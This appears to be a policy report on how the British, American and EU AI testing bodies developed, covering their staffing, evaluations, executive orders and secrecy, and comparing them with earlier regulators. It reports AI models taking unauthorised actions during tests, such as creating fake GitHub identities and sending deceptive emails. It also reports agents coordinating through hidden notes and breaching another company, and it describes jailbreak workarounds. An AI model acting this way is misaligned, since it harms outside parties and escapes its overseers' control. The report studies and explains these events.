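### What $15 million buys

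IFP's cost model can be used to estimate how large a centre this money can support. It starts with an assumed salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and multiplies it by about 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, giving roughly $350,000. Overheads add 10 per cent. Contracts and grants add a further 10 per cent of the resulting total, and computing adds 8 per cent of it.

For every dollar of staff costs, the centre spends a total of 1.10 × 1.18 = $1.30. A budget of $15 million would leave about $11.6 million for staff, enough for 33 people, and about $1 million for computing. These estimates come from a planning formula, so the real split may be quite different. If the centre hires cheaper junior staff or borrows computers from other agencies, it can employ more people. Still, 33 is about the size UK AISI's technical team had reached by May 2024.

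The centre's size is more of a concern than its quality. Transformer calls its technical staff some of the strongest in Washington. They work in six teams, which cover the security of AI agents, testing in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, general assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. With 33 people, each team would average five or six.

### Federal pay and company shares

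American agencies can hire AI specialists faster than their reputation suggests. The government's personnel office has given them "direct-hire authority" for technical AI jobs until 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual ranking and selection rules. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, says that finding suitable candidates is now harder than getting them through the hiring process.

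Pay is an obvious reason. In 2025 the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Even with awards and bonuses, total pay normally couldn't exceed $250,600, the top rate for senior executives. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000, and leading researchers can earn many times that. Agencies can exceed the federal limits in some cases. The personnel office can approve "critical position pay" for particular jobs, and IFP notes that NIST can use special categories for senior scientists. But agencies have to know about these options and be willing to argue for them, which takes time that a small centre may not have.

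Shares can be a bigger obstacle to recruitment than salary. Staff at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's stock, and federal officials generally can't work on matters that would affect the value of their own shares, so a recruit has to sell most of them. The government can let recruits postpone the capital gains tax, but they still miss any later rise in the share price. Someone who expects their company to be worth several times as much in a few years may give up far more by selling than by accepting a lower salary.

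The centre also requires US citizenship, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and expects staff to come to an office in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship requirement makes it easier to give staff access to secrets, but it excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies and universities. UK AISI, by contrast, hired an American, Irving, as one of its research directors.

### The EU AI Office

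The European Commission decided to create its AI Office in January 2024 and set its structure that June, under Lucilla Sioli, a longtime Commission official. The office started with about €46.5 million from existing programmes and a plan for 140 staff, and it had more than 125 in 2025. That total is not directly comparable with UK AISI's smaller one, because only some of the office's staff judge whether powerful models are safe. It includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and several of the office's units promote research, robotics and the use of AI in industry.

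Its hiring followed standard public-sector procedures more closely than Britain's did. The first advertisement for technology specialists, in March 2024, offered a standard Commission contract grade, with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month. EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive allowances, so the offer was worth more than the same salary taxed nationally. It was still modest for someone who could work at an AI company. The office didn't advertise for a lead scientific adviser until late 2024.

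In 2025 the office offered about €9 million for contractors to help it build and run evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control. Contractors can provide scarce expertise quickly, as the university panels did for the FDA in the 1960s, but the office still needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal duties, which is an advantage over both national institutes. A new British or American government could close its institute without the legislature having to repeal a law.

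The table gives the latest figures established for each body.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical (2025) | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (July 2026) | More than 125 of all kinds (2025) |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million (2025) | About $15 million (2026) | €46.5 million at the start (2024) |
| Pay for specialists | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | Usual ceiling $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses (2025) | From about €4,000 a month (2024) |
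| Computing | Shared use of national supercomputers (2025) | About $1 million a year, estimated from IFP's formula (2026) | No separate figure; €9 million for evaluation contractors (2025) |

### A new mission in June 2025

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would keep much of the institute's technical work. It would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also study foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

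The new mission had some merit, because it focused a tiny staff on dangers they could measure. But it also made the same organisation responsible for both judging the industry's products and promoting the industry's interests. Congress gave the Commerce Department a similar pair of duties for aviation in 1926, and a decade later a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids for a fatal crash.

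Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" that year and narrowed its institute's work, with little visible effect on staff or money. In the United States, the change came during rapid turnover. Kelly had left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and the centre lost two more directors within a few months of each other in 2026.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He left the post within days. Transformer says the White House stepped in four days into his tenure. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

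*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account based on unnamed sources, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go another way. Both accounts could be true, since new federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork. They differ mainly over whether the government dismissed a director or changed its mind about a candidate.

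Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government did not want the company's former employee, but according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking abilities that only about 40 organisations had access to it.

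Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research firm. He had not recently worked at a frontier AI company. He resigned on or shortly before 20 July, after about three months in the job.

### Who else would know?

A regulator of a new technology usually has to recruit from the firms it will judge. Lyman Kebler came to the government's first drug laboratory from a drug company, and Alexander Trotter had made dynamos before he advised the Board of Trade. Frontier AI regulators have fewer firms to recruit from because only a handful have trained the most capable models, and those firms keep many of their methods secret. Academics can study published models without ever seeing how a company tests an unreleased one.

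A recruit from one of these companies may be biased in its favour, or against its rivals. Selling shares removes the most direct conflict. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless the agency grants permission. A drug reviewer can easily pass one company's application to a colleague, but the head of CAISI would find it much harder to stay away from Anthropic, which makes some of the few models the centre most needs to test.

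These rules can do little to stop the prospect of a future job from influencing officials. An official who hopes to join OpenAI in two years has a reason to avoid offending it now. The first federal aircraft inspector left within three years for a manufacturer, and many of Kelsey's fellow reviewers went to drug companies. A ban on such moves would reduce the temptation, but it would also discourage people from joining the government.

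Judging by the published accounts, Burns lost the post because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and nobody has shown that he broke an ethics rule. Any researcher considering a government job now has to ask whether their old employer might fall out with the president, which is a separate danger from bias. If the best-qualified people decide the risk isn't worth it, the centre will have to choose from candidates who know less about current models, whatever it pays.

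A president needs to trust the person who reports on national security dangers, and might reasonably worry that someone who left Anthropic only recently would take its side in a dispute. The government could have kept Burns away from decisions about the company, or made him chief scientist under a more neutral director. Another compromise is to hire people like Christiano, who left OpenAI a little over three years before he joined the government. Their knowledge is less recent, but they have fewer ties.

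UK AISI has recruited people from several backgrounds. Its chief technology officer, Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director since September 2025 is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute also lacked a permanent director, but that its leaders had close links to the rest of the government and a much larger staff.

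### A third name and an acting director

After Fall resigned, Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI in addition to his main job as director of NIST, its parent agency. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director only two weeks earlier.

The centre's name changed next. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By the following day NIST was calling the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, on its careers page. News reports in July had still used the old name, so the renaming almost certainly dates from 29 or 30 September, though the department may have settled on the new name slightly earlier.

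None of the six teams was hiring, according to the same careers page. In March the centre had been inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The page doesn't include a reason for the change. The centre may have filled its places or run out of money, but either way it was no longer growing, while the models it tested were improving quickly.

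In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

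The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the arrangement as informal. Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. They have a point, because Transformer had reported in July that the centre's tests seemed to have little influence on the government's biggest AI decisions. But if three of its senior people leave for the White House, the centre, which has a few dozen staff, will have fewer experts to do the testing.

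### The first two milestones

An AI testing facility is mostly software and computing time under the agency's control, so the dates in the table are those of the first public evidence that each body had a working system. UK AISI published Inspect, the software it had built to run its evaluations, in May 2024. The American institute published its first joint test of a frontier model with UK AISI that November. Both must have had working systems somewhat earlier.

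| Milestone | Event | From ChatGPT (November 2022) | From the body's creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist, UK | One researcher in post by June 2023 | Under 7 months | 2 months from the taskforce's announcement in April 2023 |
| First specialist, US | Tabassi as chief technology officer, February 2024 | 14 months | 3 months from November 2023 |
| First specialist, EU | Technology specialists, probably the second half of 2024 | About 2 years | Under 1 year from January 2024 |
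| Own testing facility, UK | Inspect, by May 2024 | 17 months | 13 months |
| Own testing facility, US | First joint test, by November 2024 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Own testing facility, EU | Uncertain; still seeking contractors in 2025 | More than 2 years | More than 1 year |

New York's electricity commission took 11 months from its founding law to open a laboratory, and both AI institutes took about as long. The commission's laboratory was still testing meters eight years later. CAISI's future is less certain because it has no law of its own and part of its 2026 budget is a loan.

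## Frontier AI, 2023–2026: testing models before release

UK AISI and CAISI had working test systems by 2024, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its maker agrees, because no British or US federal law requires companies to submit one. The largest companies have mostly cooperated. In June 2026 the US government forced a model off the market, although results from the government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

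### How an evaluation works

The company first gives the testers access, usually by letting them send requests to a model on its servers. A model with its normal safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have done what the tester asked. Companies may therefore supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes this about CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out whether a determined user could get around its safeguards, or "jailbreak" it.

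Early testers may have had less access to models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, inferred that UK AISI had only shallow access to Anthropic's model of that name, because Anthropic described its methods for getting past refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The inference was a guess based on what Anthropic left unsaid, but the worry behind it is sound, because users have far more time than a government tester and may later find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

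Testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger they are worried about. In cybersecurity, these can be puzzles with one correct answer, or simulated networks where a model gets credit for each step. In chemistry and biology, they are often questions that experts wrote. Testers try different instructions and tools, and run each task several times because a model may succeed once and then fail. Software can score the puzzles, but an expert or a second AI model has to mark written answers.

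The first joint British and American test, in 2024, was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered biology, cybersecurity, software and safeguards. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so they could compare results without repeating each other's work. The American institute developed an AI judge to grade answers in its safeguards test (technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. Their next joint test was of OpenAI's o1, which came out that December (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

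Testers normally report weaknesses directly to the company so that it can fix them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies several early versions of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the system. CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, also writes briefings and memos for other parts of the government. The public may get a summary or a few lines in the company's own safety report, or the findings may not be published at all.

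### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills. The first was a set of "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73 per cent of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

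A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attack may need dozens of steps in the right order. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per attempt.

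Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result may understate the model's ability, since it was still making progress as it approached the token limit. But the network was an easier target than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute drew the suitably narrow conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

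The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitated an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In its account, the institute doesn't state how long it had access to the model or whether it began testing before Anthropic's announcement, so it's hard to tell whether the results could have influenced the company's decision to restrict access.

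Testing can cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that UK AISI gave two later models internet access in July and turned off important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute didn't fully understand why the models had strayed from the test environment, and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

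### From voluntary agreements to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three newer agreements, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website that month without explanation.

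President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

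A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that get a powerful model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days are counted back from this early release, not the public launch. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

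American drug companies once had to apply to the FDA and give it sixty days to object, whereas an AI company doesn't have to apply. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology could fall outside the scheme.

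Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August and briefed the leading companies on it. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Nolan's sources described the main terms:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but the briefing did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
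- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, rather than an early version.
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review.
- Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be outside it, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

The European Union's approach is more formal. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint outside experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it starts selling a model.

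### Two releases in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private groups had contributed to thousands of hours of attempts to break the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

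Three days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

A report from Amazon researchers, not a government test, triggered the export controls. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could produce the demonstration. The administration's view was very different. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access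 to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic gave more detail, but it had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor. A published government assessment could have helped outsiders decide between the two accounts.

CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer's reporting suggests that the testing and briefing made little difference, and that advisers and business leaders with access to the president had more influence.

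Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. CAISI's findings may have contributed to that decision, although Transformer attributes it to pressure from the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

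OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a more likely case of government testing changing a release. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before an American model's launch. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

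Nobody published the changes or the tests that prompted them. The White House also denied approving anything, and an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted." But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said the commerce secretary had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI would have had good reason to listen, because the government had just shut down its main rival's model. The testing probably affected the final version and perhaps the release date, but the delay began with a request from officials.

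### How independent are the measurements?

UK AISI's cyber test meets most of the definition of an independent measurement. The institute designed the networks, ran the attempts and published the result, but it relied on Anthropic for the model. CAISI has been less independent since June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new order into effect. CAISI had not resumed publishing them by November. Transformer found that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's latest models listed several vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found any that the companies left out.

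CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House, which ABC News described in November, is another difficulty. According to Reuters, the two officials due to supervise some of CAISSI's senior staff run the offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials with a stake in the results would therefore supervise the staff testing the model.

At the NSA, a single official applies a threshold that the agency helped set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Regulators often write a standard and then apply it, as New York's utility commissions did with electricity meters. But those commissions published their limits, so a manufacturer could test its own meters and dispute the result. An AI developer sees the NSA's assessment only when the government thinks it appropriate.

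Some of the testing tools come from industry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with CAISSI. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, while the best were right about 67 per cent of the time. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, work that CAISSI would have struggled to do with its few dozen staff. But Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so the benchmark is not fully independent of the industry.

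Anthropic has also promised to provide computing power for government testing and research, and to have its engineers work alongside the evaluators. A small agency will find both useful, but they would also let the company see how the government tests its models, and would leave the agency worse off if it had a dispute with the company.

### The case for secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A company could train its model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then overstate its ability. A company that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Detailed results might also show criminals and hostile governments which models to steal and how to misuse them. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted that theft by adversaries was a serious risk and that the NSA's expertise was valuable.

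Budd still asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. The centre had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in its public reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and outside researchers could build on its methods. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview suggests that publishing can be done safely. It gave success rates, token limits and the test's flaws without explaining how to carry out an attack.

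The security argument is much weaker for the August framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) only that unclassified material need not go to everyone. Deadlines, definitions and the list of officials in charge would be little help to a hacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Congressional Research Service points out that keeping sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems also creates a target for spies.

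In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. He opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that the FDA at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks and let companies contest them. He is right that there is no public standard. His claim that companies will probably suffer if they refuse testing has less support, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch and still lost its model for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a settled process instead of case-by-case decisions.

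### Tests that wear out

New York's electricity commission could use the same meter test for years, while an AI test can become too easy within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar game-like tasks. People could solve them, but frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap of almost 30 points came from how the testers ran the model, so a government that used only the standard setup would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

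UK AISI's test networks became outdated even faster. About five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the institute reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had passed that test before (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*).

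Once most models pass a test, it can no longer show which of them are more dangerous. The institute planned harder test networks with active defenders, but skilled people need time to build each one. The NSA's threshold will also need updating, or it will soon cover either every new model or the wrong ones.

A test result from April didn't apply to the newer version of Mythos that existed in May, even though both versions had the same name. Asking companies to submit nearly finished models, as the August framework reportedly does, reduces this problem but leaves less time to fix anything.

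### Models in use before release

An AI company can use a new model to work on its own software and research as soon as the model is trained, so a review shortly before launch may come months after the first risky use. A drug company, by contrast, can't learn much from a new drug until patients take it.

A test before public release would have come too late to prevent a 2026 incident at OpenAI. In early May, AI agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to a conference talk that Nolan describes. They then shared partial exploits and divided up work, and the episode ended in a breach of another company, Hugging Face.

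The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a model's release to outsiders, so the order doesn't require anyone to review a model that stays inside the company. The framework may go a little further, since it reportedly limits employees' access while the government has the model, but that restriction lasts at most 30 days and applies only if the company volunteers. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The June export controls applied within Anthropic because they covered its foreign employees, but only after the company had released the models.

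The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that a government willing to block dangerous models might also stop companies from fully automating AI development. To enforce such a rule, officials would need to know what a company was doing with models it had never offered for sale.

### The last two milestones

The dates count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and from each body's creation, as for the first two milestones.

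| Milestone | Event | From ChatGPT | From the body's creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision on its own measurement, UK | None on a release; companies repaired safeguards after its tests | Not reached | Not reached |
| First decision on its own measurement, US | Uncertain; possibly the changes to GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | 3 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| First decision on its own measurement, EU | None known | Not reached | Not reached |
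| Able to refuse a product before sale, UK | No such power | Not reached | Not reached |
| Able to refuse a product before sale, US | No such power at CAISSI; the Commerce Department forced a withdrawal after release in June 2026 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Able to refuse a product before sale, EU | Power to restrict or withdraw a model since August 2026, but no approval before sale | Partly, 3 years 8 months | Partly, 2 years 6 months |

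The American export controls barred only foreigners, but they removed Fable 5 from the whole market because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A similar order would have less effect on a company that could check its users' nationality, because it could comply and keep selling the model to Americans.

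## The lags compared, and what made them shorter or longer

The lag for AI looks short mainly because governments decided to act sooner. Once governments had decided, the American and British testers worked no faster than New York's electricity commission had in 1908.

Each cell in the table gives the years from first use, then the years from the legal mandate. A question mark means the date is uncertain or the event only roughly matches the milestone. A plus sign means the agency hadn't reached the milestone after that many years.

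| Technology and agency | First use; mandate | First specialist | Own testing facility | First decision on own measurement | Able to refuse before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, New York City's commission | 1882; 1907 | 26 / under 1 | 26 / under 1 | 27 / 2 ? | 27 / 2 |
| Drug safety, FDA | No date; 1938 | Before mandate | Before mandate | – / 3 ? | – / 0 |
| Aviation, Aeronautics Branch | 1903; 1926 | 23 / under 1 | 24 / 2 ? | 23 / under 1 | 23 / under 1 |
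| Radio, Commerce Department and radio commission | About 1900; 1910 | 11 / 1 | 21 / 11 ? | Uncertain | 27 / 17 |
| Telephone, ICC and then FCC | 1876; 1910 | 60 / 26 ? | 94+ / 60+ | 94+ / 60+ | 101 / 67 |
| Broadband, FCC | 1995; none | Before 1995 | 16 / – | 16 / – ? | No such power |
| Online services, FTC | 1995; none | 15 / – ? | 17 / – | Uncertain | No such power |
| Frontier AI, UK | 2022; 2023 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 4+ / 3+ | 4+ / 3+ |
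| Frontier AI, US | 2022; 2023 | 1.2 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 3.6 / 2.7 ? | 4+ / 3+ |
| Frontier AI, EU | 2022; 2024 | 2 / under 1 ? | Uncertain | 4+ / 2+ | 3.7 / 2.5, in part |

Some of these starting dates are substitutes. The electricity date is firm enough. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the opening of Edison's Pearl Street station, which it counts as the country's first commercial central power station, to 4 September 1882. But the telephone row starts from the first patent and the aviation row from the first flight, and both came before any real business. Counting from the first scheduled passenger service, in 1914, would take about ten years off the aviation figures. People have sold medicines for as long as there are records, so drugs have no starting date. Neither the British nor the American AI body has a founding statute, so the second figure for each is counted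 from the government's announcement.

New York's commission got a laboratory almost 26 years after Pearl Street opened. Nearly 25 of those years passed before the legislature created the commission. The American AI institute had a working test system two years after ChatGPT's release, and the government announced the institute 11 months into that period. So almost all of the difference between the two lags comes from the years before anyone gave officials the job.

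A mandate didn't always produce technical competence quickly. Federal officials had authority over telephone companies for 60 years before anyone outside the industry broadly examined AT&T's technical claims. Regulators also gained legal power and technical ability in different orders. Congress let drug and aviation officials refuse products almost at once, while the AI bodies built their test systems first and mostly still can't refuse products.

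### Adjusting for the speed of adoption

A two-year lag is long if half the country starts using the product in that time. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 46 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI at the end of 2024 and 62 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Electricity took about 46 years to reach a similar share after the Pearl Street power station opened. *An Electrical Nation*, a newspaper item from the period, reports that 62 per cent of the population lived in wired homes in about 1928.

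Other records allow the same comparison for telephones, radio and the internet. *Selected Communications Media*, a Census Bureau table, gives the share of households with a telephone for most years from 1920. Pew Research Center found that 14 per cent of American adults were online in 1995, and its *Americans' Internet Access* (2015) gives yearly figures from 2000.

| Milestone | Date | Share using the technology |
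|---|---|---|
| New York commission's electrical laboratory | May 1908 | About 9% of homes |
| New York's power to refuse a type of meter | July 1909 | About 11% of homes |
| Radio monitoring station at Grand Island | 1930 | 39% of homes |
| FCC's telephone engineers | By 1936 | 33% of homes |
| Outside panel on telephone equipment | 1970 | 90% of homes |
| Registration of telephone equipment | 1977 | 96% of homes |
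| FTC's first chief technologist | November 2010 | 76% of adults |
| FCC's broadband testing devices | March 2011 | 79% of adults |
| American AI institute's first joint test | November 2024 | 46% of adults under 65 |
| American power to refuse an AI model before sale | Not reached by mid-2026 | 62% of adults under 65 |

Drugs are missing because nearly every household already used some medicine. Aviation is missing because no survey counted how many Americans had flown by 1926, though the share was surely tiny. Adoption can also fall. Between 1929 and 1933 the share of homes with a telephone dropped from 42 to 31 per cent as families gave up their telephones in the Depression, so the FCC's engineers arrived when telephones were less common than in 1920.

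*The System Builders*, a set of teaching slides, puts household electrification at 8 per cent in 1907 and 16 per cent in 1912. At that average rate of 1.6 points a year, about 9 per cent of homes had electricity in May 1908, when New York's laboratory opened. When the American AI institute published its first joint test, 46 per cent of working-age adults were using the technology, about five times the 1908 share of homes with electricity.

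To open at the same level of adoption as the AI institute, 46 per cent, New York's laboratory would have had to open around 1923, 15 years later than it did. The slides give 34.7 per cent of homes for 1920. Growth from there to 62 per cent in 1928 averages 3.4 points a year, which puts 46 per cent at around 1923. The calendar lag fell from almost 26 years to 2, a factor of 13. The time the technology took to reach 46 per cent fell from about 41 years to 2, a factor of 20.

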